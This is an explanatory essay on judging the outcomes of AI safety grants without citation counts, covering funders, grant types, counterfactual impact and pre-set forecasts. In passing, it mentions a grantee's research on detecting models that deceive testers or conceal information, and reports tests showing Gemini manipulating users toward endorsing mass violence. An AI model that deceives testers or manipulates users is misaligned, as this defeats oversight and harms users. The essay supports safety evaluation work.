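# Evaluating the outcomes of AI safety grants without citation metrics

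## What AI safety grants pay for and what an evaluation must decide

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including a catastrophe for all of humanity. Its best-known technical branch is alignment. The UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) defines alignment as the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably do what people intend. Other people in the field test models for dangerous abilities, draft rules for governments or train newcomers. Foundations, wealthy individuals and some governments fund much of this work through grants. Evaluating a grant means finding out what resulted from it, usually to decide what to fund next.

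In most sciences an evaluator can begin by counting how often other scientists cite the grantee's papers. An AI safety grant may not produce any papers. The grantee may instead have posted the work on an internet forum, persuaded an AI company to change an internal test, or changed jobs.

### Who pays

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide's best guess is that the field had received under $5 billion in total philanthropic funding by mid-2026. A large share of that is recent, and most of it comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the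 head of its AI grantmaking put its commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million.

For the other funders the figures are rougher. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking or giving money, has these as its seven largest entries:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
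| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy (mostly advises large donors) | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |

The 2026 column totals about $1.77 billion, up from $535 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. Even Coefficient's 2025 total is uncertain. The $351 million listed covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but its staff gave 80,000 Hours an unpublished figure of over $400 million. Policy grants may explain the gap.

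The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in the fund's 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at 86%.

Governments started funding AI safety work more recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a first round of over £27 million for more than 60 projects, at £50,000 to £1 million each. AI companies contributed, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but the institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

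The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was at the small end of the market. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and untried projects. Reviewers have since re-examined some of these grants. The fund's managers closed it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of the managers, gives three reasons: other funders now ran large programmes for the same kinds of work, the managers saw better uses for their time, and the unusual grants they liked best created legal risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The old managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining balance, most of which is to go out through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share evaluators and split costs. Roughly $0.9 million went as a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at the same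 host with a new team under Lowe Lundin.

More money is probably coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Coefficient, meanwhile, has shortened its investigations, which leaves it more to find out after it pays a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation.

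### Five kinds of grant

A research stipend pays one person or a small group to work on a question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $202,000 for research led by James Payor. The result first appears as text or code, often on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field publishes. If the work is useful, it later influences what other researchers do or how an AI company trains and tests its models, though the company has no duty to disclose where it got the idea.

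Career-transition support covers someone's living costs while they retrain or look for work in the field. The outcome to look for is a job, which may come a year after the last payment, and the funder will not hear of it unless somebody asks. Some recipients also write a paper during the grant, but a weak paper does not mean the grant failed if its aim was to make the person employable.

Seed grants pay to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for more founders. Within a year an evaluator can see whether a new organisation exists, whom it has hired and whether other funders have joined, but judging the quality of its work takes longer. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours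 about seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major lab. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

Training programmes produce their results less directly, through participants' later careers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS, a research fellowship, and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. According to 80,000 Hours, many people at government AI safety institutes built their experience in grant-supported fellowships or research programmes. An evaluator would therefore have to look for the effect of such a grant in the work of people now employed at other institutions, where it is hard to separate from the talent they had before the programme.

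Policy and public advocacy grants try to influence officials, legislators and voters. Their effects appear in press coverage, polling, the wording of a bill, or a regulator's procedures. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) includes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions. If that grant succeeds, the institutions carry on as before. An evaluator would see no change, and would have to work out whether anyone had seriously meant to close the institutions.

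### One grant, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a fund pays a software engineer $40,000 to spend six months on AI safety research. She writes two forum posts about detecting when a model deceives its testers, and afterwards an AI company hires her for its safety team.

The **output** is what the grantee produced, here the two posts. An **outcome** is a change in other people's work or decisions, such as the company's decision to hire her. A researcher elsewhere adopting her method would be another. **Impact** is how far such changes reduced the risk from AI. A grant can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the posts might be excellent but go unread, or be mediocre and still get her the interview.

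A **theory of change** is the series of steps by which a grant is supposed to have its effect. The engineer's might be that the stipend frees up her time, she uses the time to write good posts, the posts get her hired, she improves the company's tests, and the better tests stop a dangerous model from going on sale. Writing out the steps helps an evaluator see which ones can be checked (here, the first three) and how much the outcome depends on the others. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the grant has about a 3% chance of achieving its intended effect this way.

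**Counterfactual impact** is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. Perhaps the engineer would have lived on savings and got the same job a year later. In that case, the grant's impact was one extra year of her work at the company, minus whatever another recruit would have done in that year. Evaluators can only estimate this impact because they cannot observe what would have happened without the grant.

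Funders know that most stipends like this one will probably come to little. **Hits-based giving** means funding many projects that are likely to fail, expecting a few large successes to justify the total spending. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund compares its approach to a venture capital firm's in *Our grantmaking process*, and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely but that could influence national policy.

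This way of giving is hard to evaluate because a sample of grants can easily miss the few that succeed. Suppose a fund pays for 100 such stipends at a total cost of $4 million, and two of them produce nearly all the value. A reviewer who examines 20 grants at random has a 64% chance of seeing neither, and would then report that the programme does almost nothing. A funder can also make the opposite mistake and excuse every failure by appealing to a hit that never comes, so the approach is justified only to the extent that the funder can point to actual hits. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to call any particular grant a waste under this approach, but some of the grantmakers it interviewed regret certain grants as plain errors of judgement or research.

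### Why impact stays out of sight

AI safety grants are meant to lower the risk of catastrophe, but nobody can observe that reduction in time to guide next year's grants. A catastrophe would come too late, and the absence of one is very weak evidence. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that all AI safety work together cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, or that it has no effect. If the dangerous period then passes safely, her confidence that the work helped should rise from 50% to 0.91/(0.91 + 0.90), or 50.3%. That small change reflects the work of the entire field, so one stipend's share of it would be far too small to detect.

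A funder of malaria nets can measure outcomes much more easily than a funder of AI safety, because people die of malaria every year and researchers can compare villages with and without nets. Coefficient's threshold for global health grants is that each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. It does not use that threshold for AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers at Coefficient and elsewhere mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, with rough calculations for sub-problems such as the chance that a bill passes.

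Evaluators may not even know whether a grant helped or did harm. Some of the regretted grants that 80,000 Hours heard about funded advocacy that set off a political backlash, and others funded poor research that discredited a promising approach. Similarly, the engineer in her new job may make the company's models safer, or she may help it sell more powerful ones sooner. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about her could still disagree about whether the grant did good if they hold different theories of change for safety work inside AI companies.

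### Four decisions

An evaluator has information about outputs and some outcomes, and an argument about the remaining outcomes. How much information is worth collecting depends on who will act on it.

A funder deciding whether to renew a grant wants to know what the person or team will do next. The best evidence is close to the work, such as an expert's reading of what the grantee produced, whether the grantee did what they had planned, and what their collaborators think of them. What would have happened without the first grant hardly matters, since that money is gone, but it matters a good deal whether someone else would pay for the next one. Some funders promise further money if a grantee reaches agreed milestones, which lets both sides check progress during the grant. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn a grantee about weak performance, but the grantee was still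 shocked when the grant was not renewed.

To change the mix of grants, for example by moving $2 million from stipends to training programmes, a funder needs evidence about whole groups of grants. It has to follow up both failures and successes, put jobs and research on a common scale, and estimate how much of each would have happened without the grants. An expert's opinion of two forum posts is almost no help with this. The average past return isn't quite the right measure either, because the next $2 million may go to weaker applicants than the last. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accounts for this by having evaluators specify how much value further funding would add for each applicant.

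A donor choosing between grantmakers has to assess their judgement, and one good result is little evidence of that. The engineer's grant may have been a shrewd bet or a lucky one. To tell the difference, a donor needs to know what the grantmaker expected at the time, which applications the grantmaker turned down, and how others would have chosen from the same pile. Tallinn has to make this kind of assessment because, under the fund's process, he sets how far he defers to each evaluator. Lightcone Commons opens its evaluators' records to funders for the same purpose, but warns that there are very few reliable proxies for a good grant and even fewer that are hard to game. Outsiders who try to assess a whole fund usually have less information than this. Judgement was also central to the LTFF's closure. The manager who announced it considered the track record "mostly a reflection of particular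 people's judgement", and thought a new team should not inherit the name.

Donors cannot check most of what a fund reports, so they need a complete account of where the money went, which grants disappointed, and which claims an outsider could verify. Some grantmakers cannot provide all of this because they work on sensitive matters that they cannot publish. Spending is the easiest thing to report. Coefficient Giving reasonably presents its dollar totals as a "proxy" for how many promising opportunities it is finding, but spending happens before a grant produces its first output.

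Evaluators should check whether a reported success came before or after the grant. Founders Pledge reports a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research organisation, for new tests for the European Union's AI Office. The result to look for is whether the Office uses them. FAR.AI's earlier tests had shown that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That drop happened before the grant, so evaluators should not count it as a result of the $500,000.

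## How science funders use citations, and why the method transfers poorly

According to *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009), evaluators began scoring individual researchers and institutions by their papers and citations in the early 1980s. In a typical evaluation of a science funder today, the evaluator finds the papers that each applicant published, adjusts the citation counts for differences between fields, and compares funded applicants with unfunded ones.

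### From a grant to a citation score

Finding researchers' papers can be difficult. In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), Heyard and Hottenrott studied people who applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main research funder, between 2005 and 2019. They looked up 11,228 researchers in Dimensions, a publication database, and used ages, fields and institutions to distinguish people with the same name. They still could not find or uniquely identify 22% of them.

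Some databases also record the grant numbers that authors acknowledge in their papers. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used these numbers to link US education grants to researchers, then collected everything those researchers had published. Both studies therefore measure a person's whole output before and after the grant, which avoids having to decide which papers the grant paid for.

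Raw citation counts are a poor way to compare people in different fields. In the Swiss data, a life scientist's work collected 185 citations a year on average, against 26 for a researcher in the social sciences or humanities. Life scientists write more papers, and each paper also tends to collect more citations. The usual correction is the **field-normalised citation score**:

score = c / e

Here c is the number of citations to the paper, and e is the average number for papers of the same field, year and type. If a computer vision paper from 2022 has 30 citations and similar papers average 12, its score is 2.5. A philosophy paper from that year with 6 citations scores 3 if similar papers average 2. The world average is 1 by construction, and an evaluator usually reports the mean score across all of a funder's papers. Heyard and Hottenrott's version, the field citation ratio, adjusts for field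 and year only, and is available only for papers more than two years old.

The adjustment for year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso calculated that a life-science article from 1980 needed 98 citations to rank in the top 5% for its year, while one from 2000 needed 57.

Even after these corrections, a few papers can dominate the mean. In the Swiss data, 6.8% of researchers accounted for half of all citations. Many evaluators therefore also count how many papers exceed a high citation threshold, such as the top 1% for their year.

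### Funded and rejected applicants

A high citation score does not show that the grant helped, since funders pick people who were already doing well. The evaluator needs to know how similar people did without the money, and rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group.

Whether a funder seems to have chosen well can depend on which rejected applicants the evaluator compares with the winners. Bornmann and colleagues examined 370 psychology applications to a Dutch research council, which funded 119 of them. They compared applicants by h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In the three years after applying, the winners averaged 3.1, compared with 2.4 for all rejected applicants and 3.5 for the 119 rejected applicants with the best earlier citation rates. Most of the differences after the application were not statistically significant,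 so neither gap is strong evidence of how well the council chose.

Heyard and Hottenrott tried to make the funded and unfunded groups comparable by matching. They used each researcher's age, gender, field, type of institution and publication record to estimate the probability of getting a grant. Then they paired each funded researcher with an unfunded one in the same field and year who had a similar probability and similar grades from reviewers. The estimated effect of funding is right only if luck decided who got the money among people who look alike on all these measures. Close matches were also scarce, so about a tenth of the researchers in the comparison group were each used as a match more than 160 times.

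**Regression discontinuity** relies on the funder's selection rule instead. Suppose a funder scores every application and pays for all those at or above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the line should be nearly identical, so if later outcomes jump at the line, the money is the likely reason. The evaluator fits an equation such as:

Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + γD(S − c) + ε

Y is the later outcome, such as the number of papers published within five years. S is the applicant's score, c is the cutoff, and D is 1 if the score is at or above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The terms with β and γ allow outcomes to rise with the score at different rates on each side of the cutoff. α is the expected outcome of an unfunded applicant at the cutoff, and ε covers everything else that affects Y. τ, the quantity of interest, is the size of the jump at the cutoff. If the fitted line for rejected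 applicants reaches 4 papers at the cutoff and the line for funded applicants starts at 5, the grant led to one additional paper for an applicant at the cutoff.

The main assumption is that, without any grants, expected outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. It fails if staff raise a favored applicant's score from 69 to 71 to clear a cutoff of 70. Funders also sometimes reject an application above the cutoff or fund one below it. An evaluator can correct for these exceptions by dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of funding. If that chance rises from 20% to 80% at the cutoff and output rises by 0.6 papers, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6/0.6, or one paper. The correction works only if crossing the cutoff affects applicants through the grant alone.

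Regression discontinuity relies on a jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff, and too much discretion leaves hardly any jump. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of a US training award for young health researchers, concludes that the method does not fit many science-funding schemes. Heyard and Hottenrott avoided it partly because the Swiss cutoff moved with each pool of applicants. They also expected the effect of a grant to vary between researchers, and the method estimates that effect only for those near the cutoff. This is a serious limit for a funder that practises hits-based giving, because its best grants may have gone to applicants far above the cutoff, where there are no similar unfunded applicants to compare them with.

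### What the studies found

Swiss grants led to about one extra article in each of the following three years. An average researcher without a grant published 4.64 articles a year, and a similar one leading a funded project published 5.6. The citation results were weaker. In the first year, 67% of funded researchers had an average field citation ratio above 3, compared with 62% of similar researchers without grants. By the third year, both groups were at 66%. An evaluator who compared the funded researchers only with the world average of 1 would have greatly overestimated the grants' effect on citations, because the unfunded researchers were nearly as far above that average.

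Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used regression discontinuity on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research. According to Heyard and Hottenrott's summary, a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years. That is much less than the Swiss estimate, though the two studies cover different groups of applicants. Jacob and Lefgren thought their figure understated the effect of funding, partly because rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere. This other money is a problem if the evaluator wants to know what research money achieves. But if the funder wants to know its own counterfactual impact, the other money belongs in the comparison, since this is a case of funder displacement.

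Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a funder that deliberately takes risks. It supports biologists for about five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees. They could not use regression discontinuity because the selection jury produced no continuous score.

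The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks, and average citations per paper would have hidden much of this pattern. However, the institute also gave its scientists generous budgets, so its tolerance of failure may not fully explain the results.

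The education study by Gao and colleagues had less favorable results. They examined 8,715 awards by the US National Science Foundation from 1990 to 2020 and compared researchers who had received their first award with others who would receive one later. After the award, publications rose in all four of the foundation's education divisions, but average citations per paper fell by 9 to 15. The fall was not statistically significant in one division. Gao and colleagues describe these as associations, because people who win earlier may differ from people who win later.

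Grants can lower the average number of citations per paper without doing harm. Suppose a researcher would have written ten papers averaging 30 citations, and a grant lets her write two more that get 6 each. Her total rises from 300 to 312 while her average drops from 30 to 26. The two extra papers might still be worth having, particularly in education, where the intended readers include teachers who do not cite papers.

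In *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity*, Ding and Bu (2024) studied 9,501 social science grants from the same foundation and found that both output and citation impact went up. Ding also co-wrote the education study. Their method uses factors that should affect a researcher's chance of funding without directly affecting the research, such as familiarity with the grant programme. That assumption is debatable because well-connected researchers may get cited more anyway. An evaluation in Chile, cited by Heyard and Hottenrott, found about two additional publications per grant and no effect on citations. So the evidence that grants produce more papers is fairly consistent, but the evidence on citations is mixed even in fields where the databases work well.

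### Does the method fit AI safety?

The citation method depends on five conditions:

- Databases index most of what grantees produce.
- The comparison field is stable enough to give a meaningful average.
- The funder can wait several years for an answer.
- Citations track use by the people the work is meant for.
- Researchers stay in jobs where they publish.

Several bibliometric studies, which count papers and citations across a whole field, help to test these conditions for AI safety.

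#### Indexing

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers by five AI companies and six US universities. Their main source, the open database OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic, and it omits work that companies publish only on their own websites. They scraped Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites to fill the gap, but their data still appear to lack an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. That paper would have raised their citation total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research by 73%, from 17,709.

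Other researchers drew the boundary differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched conference proceedings.

| Study | Where it looked | Safety papers | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science and Scopus, plus papers linked to 11 influential ones, up to November 2023 | 383 | Most preprints, all forum posts |
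| Strauss and colleagues | OpenAlex and two company websites, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | Work without an author at the 11 chosen institutions |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 | Preprints, papers that mix safety with ethics |

None of these searches would reliably find the work of an independent researcher living on a stipend. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central places for discussion in parts of the field, and that their review leaves them out. Juric, Sandic and Brcic had already warned in *AI safety* (2020) that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints, blog posts or comments on them. They added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had chosen for security reasons not to publish most of its work.

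#### The comparison field

A field-normalised score divides a paper's citations by the average for its field, but it is unclear which average to use for AI safety papers. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers was about noise and outliers in data. Juric and colleagues found that the journals with the most technical safety articles were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*. A grantee studying whether models deceive their testers works on quite different questions, for a different audience.

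The choice of comparison group can determine whether a paper looks successful. Suppose this person's paper has 24 citations. If machine learning papers from that year average 12, it scores 2.0 and looks like a success. If papers on deception by AI models average 30, it scores 0.8 and looks mediocre. Both comparisons are defensible, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, or report both.

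The bibliometric studies consistently show that publication has grown quickly since about 2015, which makes the average citation count less stable. Adjusting by year helps, since papers from the same year all benefit from the growth. It doesn't help much with a preprint posted in January 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025, because the evaluator has to decide which year it belongs to. If the database uses the later date, the paper is compared with work that has had a year less to collect citations.

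#### Time

Bornmann and colleagues counted papers from the three years after each application, and Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists for more than a decade. AI safety funders can rarely wait that long. If a six-month stipend starts in January 2027 and the paper comes out that December, the Swiss version of the citation score will not be available until about the end of 2029. If Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026 holds, its AI commitments in 2025 and 2026 will together be about eight times its 2024 total, all made before a three-year citation study of the 2024 grants could begin.

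#### Citations and use

In basic science, the people who use a result are mostly other scientists, and they usually cite what they use, so a citation is decent evidence of an outcome. AI safety grants often aim to influence a company's testing team or a government official, and neither has much reason to write a paper citing the research they used.

Citation counts also depend partly on who wrote the paper. Strauss and colleagues found an average of 22 citations for generative AI papers from the six universities, 78 for those from the five companies and 278 for those from OpenAI alone. Some of that gap surely reflects better or more useful work, but some probably reflects the fame of the companies' products, which other researchers cite when they experiment on them. A university grantee could therefore look weak beside a company team for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

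Highly cited research in this field has sometimes also been put to use. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research, much of it highly cited, helped bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. But a method that makes a chatbot better at following instructions can attract thousands of citations because it makes the product more useful, and the citation count does not show whether the method also lowers the risk of catastrophe.

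#### Publishing careers

The condition that researchers stay in academic publishing probably fits AI safety grants worst. Azoulay and colleagues could not treat leaving science as a sign of failure because so few of their scientists left. For many AI safety grants, a move out of academic publishing is the intended outcome. If the engineer with the six-month stipend stops publishing because her new work at the AI company is confidential, her citation record will look the same as if she had given up. A rejected applicant who stayed at a university would seem to have done better.

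Companies may also give their researchers less freedom to publish than they used to. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, perhaps for competitive reasons.

Matching is also harder for people at the start of their careers. The Swiss matching relied on applicants' earlier publications, and a software engineer who wants to retrain may have none. In Roytburg and Miller's data, which cover both safety and ethics, 78% of the 20,690 authors have only one paper, so an evaluator would have very little to compare for most individuals. This does not show that they left the field, since many are presumably students or publish elsewhere.

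### Where counts still help

Citations still give a funder some useful information. The 2,874 papers that Roytburg and Miller found are evidence that a lot of safety research now appears at ordinary conferences. OpenAlex also includes most papers on arXiv, the preprint site where AI researchers usually post their work first. An evaluator can look these papers up with very little time or money.

Citation counts are most informative when a grant is meant to work by helping other researchers. A grant for a shared dataset, or for a benchmark (a standard test that lets people compare models), succeeds only if others use it, and most academic users will cite it. If the paper describing it has almost no citations after three years, that is evidence against the grant, whereas the same count for a private report to a regulator would mean nothing. For policy research in general, Juric and colleagues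 found too few papers up to 2019 even to rank journals meaningfully.

A high citation count is a good reason to read some of the citing papers and see whether their authors built on the work or just listed it among related studies. For a mixed group of grants, the evaluator should also report how many produced anything indexed in a citation database. If 12 out of 20 research grants led to indexed papers, the scores describe only those 12, and entering the other 8 as zeros would treat unmeasured work as worthless.

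### How the average goes wrong

A hypothetical fund makes two grants of $50,000. One grantee publishes a conference paper with a new test for dangerous advice from chatbots. The paper gets 60 citations where similar papers average 20, so it scores 3.0, but no company or government uses the test. The other grantee writes a forum post about an inexpensive way to detect when a model is concealing information. Nobody cites the post, but an AI company adds the method to its checks before each release.

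If the evaluator treats the post as an uncited paper, the fund's mean score is (3.0 + 0)/2 = 1.5, which is 50% above the world average. If the evaluator uses a database that does not cover the forum, the post isn't counted and the mean is 3.0. Either way, the fund looks good because of the grant that changed no company's or government's practice. A funder that wanted to raise its score would stop paying for forum posts, and would lose the only work that a company had used.

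Adding a comparison group does not solve this. Suppose the fund had rejected two very similar applicants, who each went on to publish a paper with a score of 1.6. The grantees' mean of 1.5 is lower, so the evaluator would conclude that the grants slightly reduced the quality of research. But one of the two grantees produced work that led an outside organisation to change what it does, and neither of the rejected applicants did. Four people are far too few to prove anything, but comparing how often the work changed what outside organisations do measures what the fund was trying to achieve.

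Using the average can also give credit to the wrong people. If the company later publishes a paper about its version of the method and that paper gets 90 citations, a database will attribute all of them to the company's staff.

### The general objections to metrics

One of the best-known complaints about citation metrics is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012. It mainly criticizes the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. The declaration recommends that institutions not use this figure to judge individual articles or scientists, or to decide on hiring, promotion or funding. It also recommends that funders consider outputs such as datasets and software, and influence on policy and practice.

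The main objection applies to evaluators who treat acceptance at a prestigious conference as proof that a paper is good, which is tempting when the paper is too new to have citations. It does not apply to field-normalised scores, because they use each paper's own citations.

The Leiden Manifesto, published in 2015 by five specialists in research measurement, sets out ten principles for using research metrics. Four of them are that evaluators should use metrics to support expert judgement, not replace it, measure performance against the mission of the research, allow for differences between fields, and avoid false precision. The manifesto also warns that indicators change behaviour. An AI safety researcher who expects a funder to count citations has a reason to choose a popular topic over a neglected one. Gao and colleagues cite the manifesto's caution but still use citations, which they report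 separately from the number of papers. That seems reasonable for a study of university researchers. The principle about missions is harder to satisfy in AI safety, because the mission is to reduce a risk and citations are only indirect evidence of that.

### Keeping the comparison

Citations therefore transfer poorly to AI safety as a measure of outcomes, except for grants that aim to influence researchers who publish. Comparing grantees with similar people who did not get the money transfers much better. In the equation for regression discontinuity, Y can be whether someone works in AI safety two years later, or how highly an expert rates their best work without knowing who received a grant, instead of a number of papers. Matching can use these outcomes too.

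To compare funded and rejected applicants later, a funder needs to record the names and scores of those it rejects, and its reasons, when it makes its decisions. It also needs permission to contact people later. A clear cutoff would let it compare applicants who fell just above and just below the line, though a small fund may have too few of them to learn much. Funders that choose grants through conversations would need to record how promising each applicant seemed at the time, because later estimates are prone to hindsight bias.

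With citations, an evaluator can search the same database in the same way for funded and rejected applicants. Replacing citations means losing this advantage, because a funder usually knows much more about its grantees, who send reports and answer emails. Suppose 25% of the people in each group produced work that an outside organisation used. If the evaluator finds 80% of these cases among grantees but only 40% among rejected applicants, the measured rates will be 20% and 10%, and a grant with no effect will seem to double the chance of success. To avoid this, the evaluator should ask both groups the same questions, spend the same time searching for each person, and report how many people in each group they could not find.

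## Writing down what success would look like before checking

An evaluator who doesn't count citations should choose another measure of success before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can be easy to justify the grant whatever happens. If an AI company hires the software engineer with the $40,000 stipend, the fund can say it was paying for a career change. If nobody hires her but other researchers read her posts, the fund can say it was paying for research. If neither happens, it can still say she learned something. If a grant has five aims that would all sound reasonable afterwards, each with an independent 20% chance of being met, the chance of meeting at least one is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

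The blogger Scott Alexander had this problem with a small grants programme that covered many fields, including AI safety. After a year he asked grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. The average rating in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* is 6.5. Alexander saw three possible explanations: people had underestimated their chances when they applied, they were inflating their progress now, or things had gone better than expected. He could not tell from the ratings which was right, because each grantee decided what "expected" had meant. One had put the funded project aside for larger work, with Alexander's approval, and gave himself a 6. Another had planned a drug for humans, switched to treating cats, and gave himself a 7. Both changes may have been sensible, but it is hard to know what either score measures.

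Writing down a numerical forecast makes it harder to redefine success later. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health, expected a $7.5 million vitamin A grant in Nigeria to avert 2,200 deaths. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* lowers that estimate to 450. Without the original forecast, GiveWell could easily have presented 450 averted deaths as a great success.

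### What to write down

The grantmaker looks through the theory of change for a step that somebody outside the project has to take, such as offering the engineer a job or deciding to use her method on another team. Her posts are not enough, since she can write them whether or not they are any good, and lower risk from AI comes too late to check. The grantmaker needs only one or two such outcomes, because a list of ten would make it possible again to choose a favourite afterwards.

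A complete record for her grant could look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Item | Career outcome | Research outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step in the theory of change | The posts get her hired | Others use her way of detecting deception |
| What counts | A full-time AI safety job that this fund does not pay for | A team she does not belong to documents its use of the method |
| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
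| Judge | A colleague who did not recommend the grant | An outside researcher |
| Probability with the grant | 50% | 10% |
| Probability without it | 30% | 3% |

If the fund makes 20 grants like this one, it should expect 10 people to have safety jobs at the end of 2028, including 6 who would have had them anyway. Finding 10 jobs at follow-up would therefore support a claim of about 4 extra ones, and finding only 6 would be a bad sign.

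The date set for checking a prediction has to be late enough for the necessary data to exist. In January 2022 GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but when that date came it had too little new data to update the estimate (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). GiveWell also concluded that it and its grantees are often too optimistic about timelines, so a funder may want to add some months to the grantee's proposed date.

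The wording of a forecast affects how well it tests a grant. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explains a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It includes one forecast, a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think its reputation reasonably good. This forecast has a date, a threshold and a judge, which is more than most grant announcements include. But the grant itself came to about $1.1 million a year, over half of the spending threshold, and asking more advisors makes it easier to find one who approves. There was also no forecast for what would happen without the grant, though the probability would presumably have been low, since Russell did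 not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money.

That missing probability is the hardest one to estimate, and it is even harder to reconstruct later. GiveWell spent $13 million on advice to Tanzania's government about treating childhood pneumonia. The share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards that goal, and GiveWell says in *Looking Back to Give Better* that it is less confident about this result than about its other reviews. A forecast made at the start of the grant of what the government would do alone would not have settled how much the grant contributed, but it would have been free of hindsight.

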